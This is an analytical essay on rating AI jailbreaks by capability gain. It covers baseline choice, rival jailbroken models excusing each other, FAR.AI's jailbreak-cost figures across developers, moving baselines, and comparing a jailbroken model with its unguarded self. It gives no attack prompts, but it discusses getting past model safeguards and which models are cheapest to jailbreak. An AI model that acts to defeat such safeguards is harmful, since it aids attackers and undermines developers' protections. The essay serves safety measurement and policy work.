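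The Forum also stresses that a score of zero doesn't mean a jailbreak is harmless or that developers can ignore it. Tom's Hardware gives the example of an attack that floods a website with traffic until it stops working. Criminals can already buy this service, so a jailbreak that provides it gives them nothing new. The score would rise if the model could organise a better attack than the ones for sale.

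The most important change is to the meaning of the top score, because the two ends of the Forum's scale now use different comparisons. At the bottom, the assessor compares the jailbroken model with existing tools, as in the formula for $G$, but at the top, with a model without safeguards, presumably the same model, as in the formula for $R$. A weak model that loses all its safeguards could therefore score 0, because it is no better than other tools, or 3, because it is as capable as it would be unguarded. A sensible assessor would probably choose 0, since the scale is meant to rank dangers, but a final version should state which comparison takes priority.

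News accounts of the Forum's basic term, capability gain, differ in a similar way. Kumari describes it as a "new or restricted capability" that the jailbreak unlocks. But a capability that one model's safeguards block may be freely available in another, so unlocking a restricted capability doesn't necessarily give the attacker a new one.

### Which alternatives belong in the baseline?

The gain from a jailbreak can be large or zero, depending on which alternatives it is compared with. Suppose a jailbroken model gives an attacker a 50% chance of completing a cyberattack. This figure and the others in the table are invented.

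| Best alternative the assessor allows | Attacker's chance with it | Gain from the jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Web search and ordinary security tools | 10% | 40 points |
| A model with published weights | 30% | 20 points |
| A rival's commercial model, used as its developer intends | 35% | 15 points |
| A rival's commercial model, also jailbroken | 50% | 0 points |

A baseline limited to web search is easy to understand, but it is out of date because many attackers can also use a language model without breaking any rules. Comparing a jailbreak only with a search engine credits the jailbreak with help the attacker could have got legitimately. The baseline should also include what the guarded model will provide without a jailbreak. If Fable 5 explains half of a task to anyone who asks, only the other half can count as a gain from the jailbreak.

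Models with published weights belong in the baseline because attackers can run them privately and nobody can withdraw them. But the largest ones need expensive hardware, and some attackers lack the skill to set them up. So the assessor should ask what a particular attacker could do with these models within a stated budget.

Whatever rival commercial models will do in normal use also counts as something attackers could already do. It is harder to justify including products that only vetted customers can use, such as Anthropic's Mythos 5, because an attacker would first have to get past the access limits. Anthropic's phrases "publicly deployed resources" and "widely available models" would exclude these products, but neither phrase makes clear whether a widely available model counts if the attacker has to jailbreak it first.

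### Two jailbroken models can excuse each other

Suppose two developers sell equally capable models, and both models have known jailbreaks. Attackers have a 20% chance of success with public tools and a 50% chance with either jailbroken model. Each developer can say that its own model's jailbreak has no capability gain, because attackers could use the other model. Yet the two jailbreaks together have raised attackers' chances by 30 percentage points.

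The argument also weakens both developers' reasons to fix the problem. If only one developer patches its jailbreak, attackers switch to the other model and do just as well. Each developer can therefore truthfully say that its own patch would achieve nothing, and attackers keep the full 30 points until both patch.

Comparing each jailbreak with what attackers could already do on a given date would partly solve this. If attackers jailbroke A first, its jailbreak scores 30 points and the later jailbreak of B scores zero. But then a developer's score depends on whether someone attacked a competitor first. If A's developer later patches A, B's score rises from zero to 30 points even though B hasn't changed.

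An assessor could instead divide the gain between the two jailbreaks by averaging over both possible orders in which they appeared. Each jailbreak adds 30 points if it came first and none if it came second, so each gets 15. This avoids the absurd total of zero. But if ten equally capable models all had jailbreaks, each would get only 3 points, so each developer would look better as more of its competitors failed.

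The simplest solution is to leave out of the baseline anything the attacker can get only by defeating another company's safeguards. A and B then each score 30 points, because each is compared only with public tools. The two scores don't add up to the total harm, but neither developer can use the other's weak safeguards as an excuse. Each developer also gets credit for a patch even if its competitor has done nothing.

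A critic could object that this rule ignores reality, because attackers will use a jailbroken rival model if they can. The objection is good when an assessor is estimating how much danger one more jailbreak adds today. A security team choosing which of several problems to fix first should count every tool attackers really have. The objection is much weaker when the question is whether a particular safeguard failed, because a safeguard that lets through what it was meant to block is faulty even if a rival model has no working safeguards.

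### Does one weak model lower the standard for all?

A single poorly protected model can have the same effect as a second jailbroken model. FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), points out that if one model refuses an attacker, the attacker can move to the next. FAR.AI found large differences between developers' safeguards, so attackers can often find a model with weaker ones.

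If models were equally useful to attackers, only the cheapest jailbreak would determine how easily an attacker could get help. By FAR.AI's figures, that price would be

$$\min(58,\; 278,\; 14{,}200,\; 14{,}200) = 58 \text{ dollars}.$$

If Anthropic raised the price of jailbreaking Fable 5 from $14,200 to $1 million, an attacker could still get help from Grok 4.5 for $58. If xAI made Grok 4.5 as hard to jailbreak as Fable 5, the lowest price would rise to $278, and Google would then have the weakest model. On these assumptions, only work on the weakest model's safeguards has an immediate benefit, which everybody shares.

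People can draw opposite conclusions from this calculation. A developer could argue that its safeguards needn't be better than the weakest competitor's. FAR.AI concludes that the weakest developers should improve, and the subtitle of *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes frontier AI as only as safe as its weakest model. The calculation can't settle which conclusion is right, because it shows where attackers can go, not who should act. But if every developer followed the developer's argument above, none would have a reason to improve until all the others had.

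A developer also has practical reasons to keep its safeguards strong while a competitor's are weak. Models aren't equally capable, so an attacker who moves from the best model to a weaker one may lose the ability they needed. Some attackers won't know that an easier target exists, or will have built their software around one company's service. The competitor may also fix or withdraw its model at any time, and a jailbreak that previously added nothing may then be the best tool attackers have left if the developer hasn't patched it.

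The case for lowering the standard is strongest when a model with published weights gives attackers the same ability. No company can patch that model, and refusing legitimate users of a commercial model achieves much less. Anthropic applies this reasoning to vulnerabilities that many widely available models can find. It prefers to let Fable 5 find them too, so that defenders can fix them.

### A baseline that keeps rising

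Measuring each jailbreak against the latest tools can also hide a danger that grows in small steps. Suppose attackers start with a 10% chance of success, then jailbreak ten new models in succession, each of which raises that chance by 5 percentage points. Assessors would record a minor gain of 5 points for each jailbreak, even though the ten together raise the chance of success to 60%.

This can happen even if nobody counts jailbroken rival models. Developers may publish the weights of similar models a few months later, and the same abilities then legitimately become part of the baseline. The scale still works correctly for each new jailbreak, but the public gets no warning of the total change.

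A supporter of the moving baseline can answer that it is meant to help developers decide which jailbreak to fix first. Fixing a jailbreak that adds nothing to today's tools is a poor use of a security team's time, even if it would have added a lot two years ago. If the baseline were frozen in 2021, nearly every jailbreak would soon get the top score, and the ratings would no longer help anyone set priorities.

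The Log4Shell example makes the moving baseline look safer than it sometimes is. Scanners that detect the flaw help defenders as well as attackers, and companies have had years to install the patch, so by the time everyone could find Log4Shell, finding it was worth much less to an attacker. For other abilities, wider access may help attackers without helping defenders as much. If several public models could write convincing ransomware, a jailbreak that produced the same ransomware would score zero, even though potential victims would be in more danger than before. A low gain is reassuring only if the alternatives are also weak or defenders can now counter the threat.

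Assessors could show the trend by publishing two gains for each jailbreak, one against current tools and one against a fixed set of tools from a stated date. In the ten-model example, the last jailbreak would score 5 points on the first measure and 50 on the second. CVSS already separates a base score, which describes the flaw itself and is meant to stay constant, from adjustments for changing circumstances, such as whether working attack code is in circulation. A jailbreak rating should at least include the date and the list of tools used for comparison. Without them, a reader in 2028 couldn't tell whether a score of zero from 2026 meant that the jailbreak was weak or that the alternatives were strong.

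### Comparing the model with itself

Comparing a jailbroken model with the same model without safeguards avoids several of these problems. The recovered share $R$ doesn't depend on rival products, so a developer can't excuse a jailbreak by showing that a competitor's model has also been jailbroken or has weak safeguards. $R$ also doesn't change as public tools improve. Nikolić and colleagues, and later Zhu and colleagues, made similar comparisons when they measured how much of its accuracy a model keeps after a jailbreak.

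But $R$ can't measure danger by itself. If a small model has no useful knowledge of cyberattacks, even a jailbreak that recovers all of its ability gives an attacker almost nothing. Suppose an attacker's chance of success is 5% with the guarded model and 6% with the unguarded one. A jailbreak that also gives 6% has an $R$ of 100%. If a stronger model gives 5% when guarded and 60% when unguarded, a jailbreak that gives 30% has an $R$ of only 45% but is far more dangerous.

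Outsiders also find $R$ hard to check, because they can rarely use a commercial model without its safeguards. The developer would have to run the comparison itself or give an independent tester access to an unguarded version. Outsiders can more easily estimate the gain over other tools, since those tools are by definition available to them, although they still need the jailbreak.

Using both figures would have made the Fable 5 dispute easier to follow. If the reported technique recovered most of what an unguarded Fable 5 could do, the safeguards had failed badly, even if weaker models could find the flaws described in Amazon's report. If it recovered only a little, Anthropic could have defended the safeguards without relying on what its competitors' models could do.
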